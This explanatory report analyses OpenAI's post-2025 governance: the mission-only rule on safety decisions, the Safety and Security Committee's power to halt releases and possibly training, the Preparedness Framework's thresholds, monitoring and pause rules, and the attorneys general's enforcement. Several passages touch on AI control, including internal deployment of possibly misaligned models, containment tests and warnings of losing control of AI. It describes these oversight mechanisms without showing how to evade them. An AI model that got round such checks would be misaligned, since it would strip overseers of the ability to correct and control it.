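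The pace of training may matter most. In its Charter, OpenAI says it is concerned about a late race to AGI "without time for adequate safety precautions". It also connected pace with safety in August 2026, when, according to Not For Private Gain, it took steps to slow training while it added safeguards. A decision to slow down after an incident therefore fits easily under the mission-only rule. But the ordinary pace of training depends on how much money OpenAI raises and how many chips it buys. If all those decisions counted as safety matters, directors could weigh shareholders' interests in little of the business, and investors would not have agreed to that lightly.

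A workable test might be whether the available options differ materially in how much harm OpenAI's models could do. Opposing the testing bill would probably qualify, as would withholding computing power from a necessary safety test, but setting a subscription price usually wouldn't. The board would need to assess the risk before it knew which duty applied, though, and the public texts don't require that assessment.

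The texts also don't assign anyone to classify decisions. By default, that would fall to the PBC's board, which runs the business. Managers would often classify a decision before the board did, by choosing whether to present it to the board as a launch date or as a risk. The SSC could bring a matter within the rule by acting on it, if it knew about the matter in time.

It is also unclear whether directors may consider shareholders' returns when deciding if an issue concerns safety. If they may, they could decide that an issue doesn't concern safety partly because that would be more profitable, and so avoid a rule meant to keep profit out of safety decisions. The more sensible reading is that they may not, because whether a decision could be dangerous is itself a safety question.

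OpenAI may have settled some of this privately. The PBC and the Foundation were to sign a contract on the SSC's approval rights and give California's attorney general a copy, so he may know more than the public does. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had still not publicly explained how it interpreted "safety and security", and suggested that it publish the relevant contract language. OpenAI might also explain this if it lists on the stock market, since investors will want to know when directors may disregard their returns.

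### The case for a wider rule and OpenAI's case for balancing

Not For Private Gain considers the mission-only rule the most important of the 20 concessions the attorneys general obtained, partly because it bars directors from sacrificing safety for shareholders' financial gain. The group had asked for the mission to prevail over all other interests in every decision, but obtained this only for decisions about safety.

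Alnoor Ebrahim, a management professor at Tufts University, argued in Fortune (2026) that changes at OpenAI "explicitly signal" that profits now have a higher priority than the safety of its products. This is wrong about the directors' legal duties, because safety is the one area where they may not consider profits. It could still be right about the company's conduct, or about decisions that affect safety but aren't labeled as safety decisions.

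OpenAI argues that its structure ensures that "mission and commercial success advance together". In the 2025 letter, its lawyers argued more fully that the company needed investors to fund its growing use of computing power. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, needed over 17,000 times as much computing power as GPT-1 had two years earlier. But many investors had declined to buy into the old structure because it didn't offer ordinary shares, and those who did invest had insisted on changes. On this view, a company that investors avoid will lose to rivals with no charitable mission and do little for humanity, despite its good intentions.

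That is a serious argument for giving investors ordinary shares, but a weaker one for letting directors balance the mission against profit. If the mission and commercial success always advanced together, a rule that put the mission first in every decision would cost shareholders nothing. Investors care about the rule because the two sometimes conflict. OpenAI can fairly reply that investors will pay less for shares if directors may set returns aside whenever they choose, and that limiting the mission-only rule makes the shares easier to value. But investors would have more certainty if the limit were clearly defined, so OpenAI's argument is also a reason to publish what "safety and security" covers.

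## What can the Safety and Security Committee stop?

The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can stop OpenAI from releasing a model, even one that has passed the company's own risk tests. It can probably also set conditions on how OpenAI trains models and uses them internally, though the public texts are much less clear about that. Its powers come from paragraphs 9 to 11 of the California Attorney General's memorandum, which Delaware's statement matches, and from two documents that OpenAI had not published as of September 2026.

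### Why the committee needs a contract

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to advise it on safety, and Altman was one of the first members. In September 2024 the board gave it a standing oversight role, without Altman and with Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The directors recorded its authority in a unanimous written consent dated 15 September 2024. (A written consent is a resolution that directors sign instead of voting at a meeting.)

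Before the recapitalization, the nonprofit managed the for-profit company directly, so a committee of the nonprofit's board could give the company orders. Now the PBC's own board runs the business, and a committee of the Foundation's board has no automatic authority over the company. Moving the committee to the PBC would have solved that problem, but its members would then have been acting for a company with shareholders. The memorandum keeps the committee in the Foundation and requires a contract to extend its authority to the PBC.

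### Paragraph 9: an "effective approval right"

Paragraph 9 confirms the authority that the committee received in 2024 and quotes one part of it, overseeing and reviewing OpenAI's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models. The committee's power to stop something comes from the contract, which must give it "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions relating to safety and security. Oversight and review alone would not give it that power.

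An approval right normally means the company can't act until the committee agrees, while a veto lets the company act unless the committee objects. The difference matters most when the committee does nothing, perhaps because nobody told it about a decision. The word "effective" could mean that the right must work in practice, which would favour the committee. It could also mean an arrangement with roughly the same effect as an approval right, such as a chance to review planned releases and object.

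The right must also be "consistent with current practice prior to the Recapitalization". That protects the committee from losing power in the deal, but it makes an undocumented practice the standard. If the committee reviewed only major releases before October 2025, OpenAI could argue that the right covers only major releases.

| Document or record | What is public | What was not public in September 2026 |
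|---|---|---|
| Written consent of 15 September 2024 | Its date and the words on oversight quoted in the memorandum | The rest of the committee's authority |
| Contract between the PBC and the Foundation | The requirement to sign it and give California's attorney general a copy | Which actions need approval, what happens if the committee doesn't respond, and how the contract can end |
| Support and Services Agreement | The PBC's general duty to provide the Foundation with staff and resources | What the PBC has actually provided |
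| The committee's decisions | Kolter's brief account in court | Which models it delayed, when and why |

Not For Private Gain (2026) asked OpenAI to publish the 2024 consent and to confirm that the committee's contractual rights would survive a stock market listing. A listing alone shouldn't end those rights. But the consent covers the nonprofit and its "controlled affiliates", and the PBC might no longer be one if the nonprofit gave up its Class N stock. The committee would then depend entirely on the contract.

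Enforcing the contract could be awkward even while the Foundation keeps control. If the PBC released a model without approval, the Foundation would have to act against a company with almost the same directors. OpenAI must at least send California's attorney general any material amendments "promptly".

### Paragraph 10: a chair outside the PBC's board

The committee's chair must be a director of the Foundation but not of the PBC. This requirement doesn't apply to the other members. Kolter was the only Foundation director who wasn't also a PBC director at the closing, so the other members must all have been directors of both.

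Kolter can attend every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, but he can't vote. He also receives all the information that the directors regularly receive, and anything else they receive about the safety and security of AI and AGI. He can therefore follow their discussion of a risky release before they reach a decision.

Kolter's right to information under paragraph 10 depends on what managers tell the PBC's board. If they don't report a failed containment test to the directors, they don't have to report it to him either. The committee can demand reports under OpenAI's own safety rules, but it has to know enough to ask for them.

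### Paragraph 11: stopping a release that the rules allow

The Safety and Security Committee can require "mitigation measures", including halting the release of a model or AI system, even where "the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit release". The thresholds are therefore a minimum, and OpenAI can't answer an objection from the committee just by showing that a model meets them.

There are good reasons for this discretion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which contains the thresholds, treats any single capability test as a lower bound on what a model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out its capabilities. The framework also excludes some risks, including political persuasion, which OpenAI handles through other policies. The committee could halt a release over such a risk if it counted as a safety issue.

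Paragraph 11 is less clear about models that customers already have. "Halting the release" doesn't naturally describe withdrawing a product, but "mitigation measures" is broad enough to include restricting one or switching off a dangerous feature.

OpenAI promises, with no end date, that the committee "has and will continue to have" the authority to halt releases. But the next sentence allows for changes, since it requires the Foundation to give California's attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. The two sentences are consistent if the Foundation may adjust the committee's powers but may not abolish its power to halt releases. There is no minimum notice period for these changes, whereas the Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change in the PBC's mission. The attorney general doesn't have to consent to changes in the committee's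 authority.

### Can the committee stop training or internal use?

The memorandum doesn't expressly give the committee the power to halt training. The committee's strongest explicit power is to halt a "release", which ordinarily means giving outsiders access. A lawyer for the company could argue that "up to and including" makes this the upper limit of the committee's power.

Paragraph 9 supports a wider reading. It covers model development as well as deployment, and the approval right extends to actions relating to safety and security "as described above", which includes development. The right therefore seems to cover a decision to train a model in an environment with known security holes. The company might reply that the committee oversees "processes and practices", and that a single training run is neither. That reply would be weak if the run departed from an approved practice, or if the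 practice itself was the problem.

The committee can probably require safeguards during training and forbid OpenAI to continue without them. In practice, this could halt some training runs, for example if the committee ordered that no model train with internet access until engineers had repaired a faulty barrier. It is harder to find a power to cancel a run on the grounds that the resulting model might be too capable, although the unpublished contract may contain one.

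A model used only inside OpenAI hasn't been released, but it has arguably been deployed. The *Preparedness Framework* counts "significant agents deployed only internally" among the deployments it covers. The committee's approval right should therefore apply to important decisions about internal agents.

OpenAI has paused training for safety reasons at least once. In August 2026 it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The pause followed the Hugging Face incident and early signs that Astra, a forthcoming model, had dangerous hacking abilities. As far as is publicly known, the company made these decisions itself, so they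 don't settle whether the committee could have ordered it to stop training.

A board committee would also be too slow for many decisions during training. OpenAI aims for its monitoring to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. When a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Directors can't do that work, but they can insist on the rule and check whether staff follow it.

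### The committee and the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published the first version of its rules for judging dangerous capabilities, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, in December 2023, before the committee existed. The April 2025 version covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that can improve itself. In each area, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it could significantly amplify existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of severe harm. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and a Critical model also needs them during development.

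If OpenAI wants to release a model that may have reached the High capability threshold in biology, staff test it and put the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members OpenAI's leadership appoints for one-year terms, decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, staff describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. The group can then recommend release, more testing or stronger protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision, and he can make it without the group's participation.

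The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) comes last in the framework's process. It gets "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from the leadership. The framework gives the power to reverse a decision, if necessary, to "the Board".

The framework gives the committee a weaker position than the memorandum does. It lets a release go ahead once the chief executive approves it, unless the board intervenes, whereas an approval right would require the committee to agree first. It is also unclear which of OpenAI's two boards can intervene, because the framework was written when the committee's parent board was the relevant one. The memorandum should prevail, since OpenAI agreed to it with a regulator six months after the framework. But an employee who read only the framework wouldn't learn that the committee can require mitigation on its own authority.

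The committee's discretion becomes more important when OpenAI changes the framework or relaxes its requirements. OpenAI may reduce its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first confirm that this has happened, judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The committee could still refuse a release that met all these conditions.

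In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, AI Lab Watch welcomed the 2025 version's attention to misaligned models in internal use. But it objected that the framework didn't generally specify how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". That leaves a lot to the judgement of the people applying the framework, and checking their judgement would be a substantial job for the committee.

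In May 2026 OpenAI also published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. Not For Private Gain called it a "watered-down version" of the Preparedness Framework and worried that OpenAI was less committed to the practices missing from the new document, such as stopping further development at the Critical level. OpenAI (2026) had said when it introduced the document that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. On this reading, the new framework describes OpenAI's legal obligations and doesn't replace the Preparedness Framework. That is plausible, but it means the company can more easily change some of its stricter promises.

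Astra tested one of those promises. The April 2025 framework contained no detailed safeguards for Critical models because OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in Astra. Later that month, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical, and Not For Private Gain found the update still hadn't appeared. The group complained that OpenAI was improvising Astra's safeguards when it should have had standards ready.

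OpenAI said its new measures were part of a wider tightening of standards as models became more capable, not solely a response to the Hugging Face breach, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. This account doesn't explain why the update was late.

In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that the company should need structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said the company was working on a framework to codify this. If the framework also required the SSC to approve the documentation, the committee would have a clear power to stop training. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a revised Preparedness Framework.

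The committee ought to have a say in the revision, because rules for deciding when a model is too dangerous are surely "safety and security processes", which the approval right in paragraph 9 should cover. Yet under the 2025 framework, proposed changes go to the Safety Advisory Group and then to the leadership, with no mention of the committee. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, staff present material updates of that document to the committee "for oversight", which is also less than approval. The private contract may require more.

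### What the committee has done with its powers

The best public evidence is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in the trial of *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's suit against OpenAI. Kolter said there were "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said the committee's requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed models on many other occasions. According to Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, he said the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

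Kolter's testimony is decent evidence that the committee affects releases. He gave it in court, and the delays he described were a disadvantage for a company competing to release models quickly. His mention of a "final review" also suggests that OpenAI waits for the committee before releasing at least some models, which would support reading the contract as a true approval right.

The committee "requested" delays but may not have ordered them. The public doesn't know which models were involved, how long the delays lasted, or whether they came before or after the recapitalization. The lack of resistance could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything they strongly opposed. Blocking the release of a finished model for six months would be a much better test of that authority.

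Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging and judged OpenAI compliant with paragraph 11. It asked when and why the committee had acted. In September 2026, InternetUA, a Ukrainian news site, relayed a TechCrunch report that the committee has the final say on releases such as Astra's. Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

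### Who does the committee's work?

The committee's members are part-time directors who oversee a company with thousands of employees. In November 2025 Not For Private Gain argued that the members would need full-time staff and outside experts to avoid becoming a rubber stamp. Ten months later the group found no public evidence that the Foundation had anyone dedicated to overseeing the PBC. The Foundation had made its first full-time hires only in March 2026, mainly for grants and general operations, and had no chief executive.

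Paragraph 13 of the memorandum requires the PBC to provide, free of charge, the staff, research access and other resources that the Foundation reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. A shortage of staff would therefore be largely the Foundation's responsibility, unless the PBC refused a request. Not For Private Gain rates OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with this paragraph, but if the Foundation never asked for staff, the PBC may not have broken it.

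PBC employees would know the models well, but they might hesitate to criticise managers who decide their promotions. The Foundation could hire its own specialists instead. Twenty of them at $1 million each would cost $20 million a year, or 2% of the $1 billion in spending it pledged in March 2026.

Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the Foundation's role differently at the trial. When a lawyer asked whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research, Taylor indicated that it did not, and said the PBC "is the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety". He called the nonprofit "not a research organization" but a "grantmaking organization".

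Taylor was answering a question about research, and the Foundation can oversee safety without doing the research itself. But his description left out that oversight role, which the attorneys general had insisted on keeping in the nonprofit, and it assigned safety to the company that the nonprofit is supposed to oversee. The OpenAI Foundation's home page gives a similar impression by presenting three "initial priority programs", including life sciences and AI resilience, as the way it advances the mission.

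The committee gained an expert soon after Not For Private Gain's September report, when Paul Christiano joined it and the Foundation's board. Christiano helped develop a standard method of training language models from human feedback. Raj reports in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* that Christiano is also a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. That gives the committee a second member who can watch the PBC's board without having to balance shareholders' interests.

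Christiano will probably take the job seriously. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversibly losing control of AI in the very near term, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He also said outsiders should judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". His appointment improves the committee's expertise, but he can't replace a staff that follows the company's work every day.

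The committee also depends on employees' willingness to report problems, especially because it has no staff of its own. In October 2026, three safety researchers dismissed by OpenAI wrote an open letter to the committee and other bodies, asking OpenAI to preserve its ability to monitor advanced models and to protect open discussion of safety. They warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking up. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI replied that the researchers had violated policies on sensitive information and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. Outsiders can't easily judge that dispute.

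Outside assessors may make the committee less dependent on what OpenAI tells it. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. Their findings could help the committee decide whether to approve a release, if it receives them before the release and has people with time to read them.

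## What else did the attorneys general require, and who can enforce it?

The attorneys general also set conditions on who sits on OpenAI's boards, what the company reports, and what it gives the Foundation for free. Either attorney general can sue over a breach. Shareholders have a narrow right to sue, and members of the public have almost none, although the conditions exist for the public's benefit.

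### A signed agreement and a statement of no objection

The California memorandum works as a contract, though it isn't called one. Bonta's office and OpenAI, Inc., as the Foundation was then called, signed it "to memorialize their agreement". It took effect when signed, and neither side can end it alone. One clause excludes any understanding outside the document, so an assurance that OpenAI gave during the talks isn't part of the agreement unless it is in the text. For instance, the memorandum doesn't mention the $25 billion that Taylor announced for health research and AI resilience, so Bonta couldn't sue for breach of the agreement over that money.

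The PBC isn't a party to the memorandum. It didn't exist on 27 October, and only the nonprofit signed, although the memorandum defines "OpenAI" to include the nonprofit's subsidiaries. If the PBC stopped publishing its yearly reports, Bonta's clearest claim would be against the Foundation, for failing to make the company publish them. That claim should work as long as the Foundation appoints the PBC's directors. If the Foundation gave up the Class N stock that lets it do so, it would still be answerable for its promises but could no longer keep them.

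By signing the California Attorney General's memorandum, OpenAI also acknowledged his authority to supervise it, which it might otherwise have disputed as a Delaware corporation. The memorandum describes the nonprofit as one of the out-of-state charities under his supervision, and in paragraph 6 OpenAI accepted that it "operates and holds charitable assets in California". OpenAI would now struggle to deny either point in court.

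Delaware's document, unlike California's, is a Statement of No Objection. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, Jennings secured OpenAI's commitments "as a condition" of issuing it. *Governor Meyer Issues Statement on Delaware Department of Justice Settlement with OpenAI* (2025), from the Delaware Governor's Office, more loosely uses both "settlement" and "agreement", and LAist's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, a republished CalMatters article, reported that both attorneys general had signed agreements.

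OpenAI clearly accepted the commitments, but Jennings's statement that she won't object is not automatically a contract. If OpenAI broke a condition, Bonta could sue under his agreement with the company. Jennings might first have to persuade a court that OpenAI had bound itself, or else rely on her general powers over charities. Those powers are strong because the Foundation is a Delaware corporation and Delaware law governs its directors' duties, so having a statement rather than an agreement may not matter much in practice.

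Most of the conditions are the same in both documents. Not For Private Gain cites matching paragraphs for nearly all of them.

| | California | Delaware |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Agreement signed by both sides | Attorney general's statement, conditional on OpenAI's commitments |
| Basis of authority | Supervision of charities that do business or hold assets in the state | Representation of the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits |
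| Headquarters | Both headquarters to be in California; 21 days' notice before a move out of the state | Apparently no matching condition |
| Court for disputes | San Francisco Superior Court | None mentioned in the public announcement |
| How it ends | Written consent of both sides | Presumably by decision of the attorney general |

OpenAI's promise to keep its headquarters in California is subject to the Foundation's ability to advance the mission and to both boards' fiduciary duties, so the directors could move OpenAI to Texas if they concluded in good faith that the mission required it. California Attorney General Bonta nonetheless announced "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California" in his office's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Besides its apparent concern with jobs and taxes, the promise has some bearing on oversight,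 because California's authority over an out-of-state charity depends on the charity doing business or holding assets there. If OpenAI left completely, Bonta would have to rely mainly on the contract.

### Conditions on the boards

Within a year of the recapitalization, at least one Foundation director besides the SSC's chair had to serve only on the Foundation's board. California's text refers to "at least one current NFP director", which could mean that somebody already on both boards in October 2025 had to leave the PBC's board. But Delaware's summary only requires the Foundation to have at least two directors who aren't on the PBC's board, and a newcomer would satisfy that. The looser reading is more sensible, because the aim is to have more directors without a second loyalty to the PBC, and a new director such as Christiano serves that aim at least as well as an existing one.

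A majority of the PBC's directors must be independent, which Delaware law doesn't require of public benefit corporations. An independent director can't be an employee or a manager, which outsiders can easily check. She must also have no relationship or interest that could compromise her judgement, "in the determination of the PBC Board". The directors therefore decide whether they are independent. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that OpenAI already counts some directors as independent despite their ties to the company through other organisations. An attorney general could probably overturn a finding of independence only if no reasonable board would make it.

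A person can sit on the boards of both the Foundation and the PBC and still count as independent, so the rule limits management's influence more than it limits the PBC's influence over the Foundation.

The PBC must have three committees made up entirely of independent directors: one for audit and risk, one for pay, and one for nominations and governance. Altman can't sit on any of them. US stock exchanges have similar rules, but generally exempt a company if one holder has more than half the votes for directors. If the PBC went public, it could probably claim that exemption because the Foundation alone appoints its board, but the attorneys general's condition would still apply. The memorandum also requires "robust" governance guidelines and conflict-of-interest policies, but doesn't specify what they must contain.

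### Services, teenagers, reports and meetings

The free services that the Foundation can reasonably request from the PBC include access to intellectual property, AI models and the tools for building on them, staff, research and day-to-day support. Suppose the Foundation wanted 50 engineers and free use of OpenAI's best model to help hospitals find weaknesses in their computers. The PBC could reply that ten engineers would be enough, but the Foundation's board would make the final decision on what was reasonable. The PBC couldn't end the services contract without the Foundation's written consent. But it could insist on terms that preserve the value of its intellectual property, so the Foundation probably couldn't publish the model for anyone to copy.

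The condition on teenagers is much weaker. In paragraph 12, OpenAI promises to "continue to undertake measures to mitigate risks to teens and others". Two months before the agreement, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, had alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT coached him on how to kill himself, according to LAist. Yet the paragraph specifies no safeguards, such as age checks or alerts to parents, and no standard for deciding whether OpenAI has done enough. OpenAI could take a few modest measures and claim to comply. Consumer-protection law and private lawsuits over injuries are likely to put more pressure on the company than this condition will.

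The PBC must also publish reports at least once a year that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission". This is a gain for the public, because an ordinary Delaware PBC has to report only to its shareholders, and only every two years. But the memorandum doesn't specify what the reports must contain or require an outside audit, and the word "demonstrate" suggests that there will be progress. A promotional account of ChatGPT's usefulness might meet the requirement. Not For Private Gain called for the reports to explain how directors handle their duties to two organisations.

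Regulators can learn more in private meetings. Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year, and senior PBC staff four times a year, or more often if needed. Delaware has the same arrangement. OpenAI must help set the agenda and provide timely information about its operations. Regulators could learn of problems in these meetings long before they would from a yearly report, if someone on their staff knows what to ask about a training run or a failed safety test.

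The memorandum lets Bonta hire consultants with that expertise at the Foundation's expense, but only to review transactions that require 21 days' notice, such as a change of control. His own office would have to pay for an engineer to examine whether OpenAI had released a model too early. The Foundation pays for the permitted reviews out of charitable money, even when the PBC wants the transaction.

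### The same people on two boards

At the closing, every Foundation director except Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. These directors therefore had to put the mission first when acting for the Foundation, but usually had to weigh it against shareholders' returns when acting for the PBC. They owe each organisation its full duty and can't use their duty to one to excuse failing the other.

Parent companies often put their own directors on a subsidiary's board to stay informed and to keep the subsidiary aligned with the parent's goals. The two boards' interests rarely conflict when the parent owns every share. But the Foundation owned only 26% of the PBC at the closing, and the other shareholders have no interest in the Foundation's charitable purpose.

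The PBC's directors could properly refuse the request for 50 engineers because those engineers would earn more for shareholders by working on products. The same people, sitting as the Foundation's board, would then have to decide whether their refusal was reasonable without considering that reason. Kolter would be the only member of the Foundation's board who had not taken part in the refusal.

Removing directors is harder still. If the PBC's board neglected the mission, the Foundation's main remedy would be to replace it, but most of the Foundation's directors would be dismissing themselves. Not For Private Gain concludes that if directors on both boards are loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power over appointments is "effectively meaningless". That is right about conflicts between the Foundation and the PBC's board as a whole, but the power could still help against one or two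 directors, or against a chief executive whom the other directors no longer trusted.

The attorneys general require directors who sit on both boards to attend yearly training on their fiduciary duties. According to paragraph 21, the training should make sure that these directors serve the mission and not "private or other interests". This describes their duties to the Foundation well enough, but it is wrong about much of their work for the PBC, where the law requires them to consider shareholders. A good trainer would have to explain both duties and how to tell which one applies. The trainers are outside lawyers and the PBC's chief compliance officer, an employee of the company that the Foundation is supposed to oversee.

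Training helps directors who want to keep their duties apart and don't know how. It does little for a director who knows the difference but whose friends, status and perhaps years of work are tied to the company's success. More Foundation-only directors would help, but the attorneys general asked for just one besides the SSC's chair. If the Foundation had met this condition by moving one of its original directors off the PBC's board, all but two of those original directors would still have sat on both boards.

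The overlap was a common complaint when the deal closed. Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation told CalMatters that there were "a bazillion conflicts of interest here". Steven Adler, who had led a product safety team at OpenAI, thought the SSC in particular needed more independence. Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, was more open-minded and told LAist's readers to watch who joined the committee, how active they were, and how they were connected to OpenAI.

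### What the attorneys general can do in court

Bonta's simplest claim would be for breach of the memorandum. If the PBC published no report for a year, he could ask the San Francisco court to order one. The memorandum contains no fines or other penalties, so the most likely result is an order to comply. A judge would find it much easier to enforce conditions with a date or a number than to order "robust" guidelines or adequate measures for teenagers.

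Both attorneys general can also sue under charity law if the Foundation's directors breach their duties. Not For Private Gain gives two examples: the directors might keep PBC directors who undermine the mission, or the SSC might allow the release of a dangerous model for commercial reasons. These duties cover far more conduct than the written conditions do. But courts are reluctant to overrule directors who informed themselves and acted honestly, and a decision made for money can usually be defended on other grounds, so an attorney general would need records or witnesses to prove a breach.

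Charity law also applies to the PBC only through the Foundation's powers, as Not For Private Gain warned in May 2025. The Foundation has no right to approve prices, for example, so if the PBC raised them in a way that hurt poor users, an attorney general could complain only that the Foundation had failed to replace the directors responsible.

Bonta would also have a claim if OpenAI had given him false information. His promise not to object, in paragraph 22, was based on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit and on OpenAI having left out no facts material to his review. Paragraph 28 adds that he relied solely on OpenAI's information and promises and gave up none of his rights. If OpenAI turned out to have concealed a much higher estimate of the value of the old claim to above-cap profits, he would no longer be bound by his promise.

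He would then have to decide what remedy to ask for. Investors have put more than $130 billion into the PBC since the closing, so a judge would hesitate to unwind the whole transaction. An order giving the Foundation more shares seems more realistic.

Paragraph 22 also makes Bonta's promise conditional on there being no material change in OpenAI's business that would require the company to update its information. The condition has no end date, but it probably applies only until the closing, because OpenAI is growing so fast that it would otherwise break the condition within months.

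### Shareholders and the public

Under section 367 of Delaware's corporation law, shareholders must together own at least 2% of a PBC's shares to sue over its directors' failure to balance the three interests. At the November 2026 valuation of $1.25 trillion, 2% is worth about $25 billion. Microsoft and the Foundation could bring such a suit, but very few others could, and the investors who qualify have the most to gain from the PBC's profits.

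If OpenAI listed on the stock market, the threshold would fall to 2% of the shares or $2 million worth of them, whichever is less. A group of employees or a small charity could afford a stake of that size. A listing would therefore let many more people sue over the mission, although OpenAI's critics have generally regarded one as a danger to the mission, with good reason.

They would still find it hard to win. The balancing duty gives directors so much discretion that a plaintiff would have to show nearly complete neglect of the mission. A claim under the mission-only rule would be stronger, because a plaintiff could point to a forbidden motive. She might also argue that section 367 doesn't apply, since it covers suits to enforce the balancing duty and the mission-only rule replaces that duty on safety issues. If a court agreed, she might not need 2% of the shares. No court appears to have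 decided this question.

Members of the public can't use either route. They aren't parties to the memorandum, and under section 365, a PBC's directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in its public benefit. Someone injured by an unsafe model could sue for the injury, but not to make OpenAI follow its mission. Otherwise, people can only ask the attorneys general to act.

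### *Musk v. Altman*

Musk's suit was the most serious attempt by a private person to hold OpenAI to its founding purpose. He had given the nonprofit $38 million in its early years. He accused Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, of "stealing a charity", and asked for damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. OpenAI's lawyers replied that his donations came without conditions and that the company had to change to compete.

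The court never decided who was right. After a three-week trial in Oakland, a nine-person jury deliberated for about two hours and found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The verdict form, which The Decoder (2026) published, shows that the jurors answered only questions about the time limit.

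Musk sued in 2024, and the cut-off for harm was August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). The jury found that any harm to him had occurred before the relevant date. The verdict therefore concerned OpenAI's earlier turn towards profit, not the October 2025 recapitalization, and it left the new structure in place without approving it. A challenge to the 2025 deal wouldn't be too late for the same reason, but whoever brought it would have to show that they had a right to sue.

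Musk called the outcome a technicality and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. That court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026. Even if Musk won the appeal, the likely result would be a decision on his original claims, perhaps after a new trial, and not the immediate end of the PBC. Neither attorney general was a party to the case, so the verdict doesn't limit what they can do.

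### Is the deal "full of holes"?

Critics told CalMatters in October 2025 that OpenAI's for-profit company could end up running the nonprofit that nominally controls it. OpenAI did not answer CalMatters' request for details on how it would protect the Foundation's independence. Orson Aguilar of LatinoProsperity, an advocacy group, said the nonprofit still operated "under the influence of the for-profit it supposedly oversees". Before the deal, Public Citizen had argued in its *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* that OpenAI had been functioning as a for-profit company since at least November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and soon took him back.

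Aguilar and Bell belong to Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits that wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. They cited Blue Cross of California, a nonprofit health insurer that moved its assets to a for-profit subsidiary in the 1990s and then gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. An independent foundation would have shared no directors with OpenAI and had no reason to protect it, but it couldn't have stopped an unsafe release if it held only stock. The coalition's plan would have served the mission better than the actual deal only if the new organisation had also received the Class N stock and the SSC's powers.

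The attorneys general said they would enforce what they had secured. Bonta promised to keep "a close eye on OpenAI", and Jennings told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". She had hired Pillsbury Winthrop Shaw Pittman, a large law firm, for the negotiations, so OpenAI had some reason to believe her. Not For Private Gain suggests that oversight might increase in practice. The attorneys general's charity powers cover less of OpenAI's business than they did before 2025, but the two offices now have specific promises to check and regular meetings for checking them.

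The critics are right that the boards' overlap leaves a large gap, and the training requirement doesn't close it. The attorneys general's vigilance therefore matters more than it would under a better design. Lawfare objected that a decision so important shouldn't rest with two state attorneys general. They have many other duties, and voters can replace them. Bonta's successors will inherit his right to regular meetings with OpenAI, but the memorandum doesn't require them to use it.

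## How does the new purpose differ from the one OpenAI registered in 2015?

The purpose OpenAI registered in 2015 was to fund artificial intelligence technology for the public's benefit, and to release it as open source where that made sense. AGI and safety don't appear in it. OpenAI had added the AGI mission to the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation by April 2020. Most of the differences between the old purpose and the present one therefore predate the October 2025 recapitalization.

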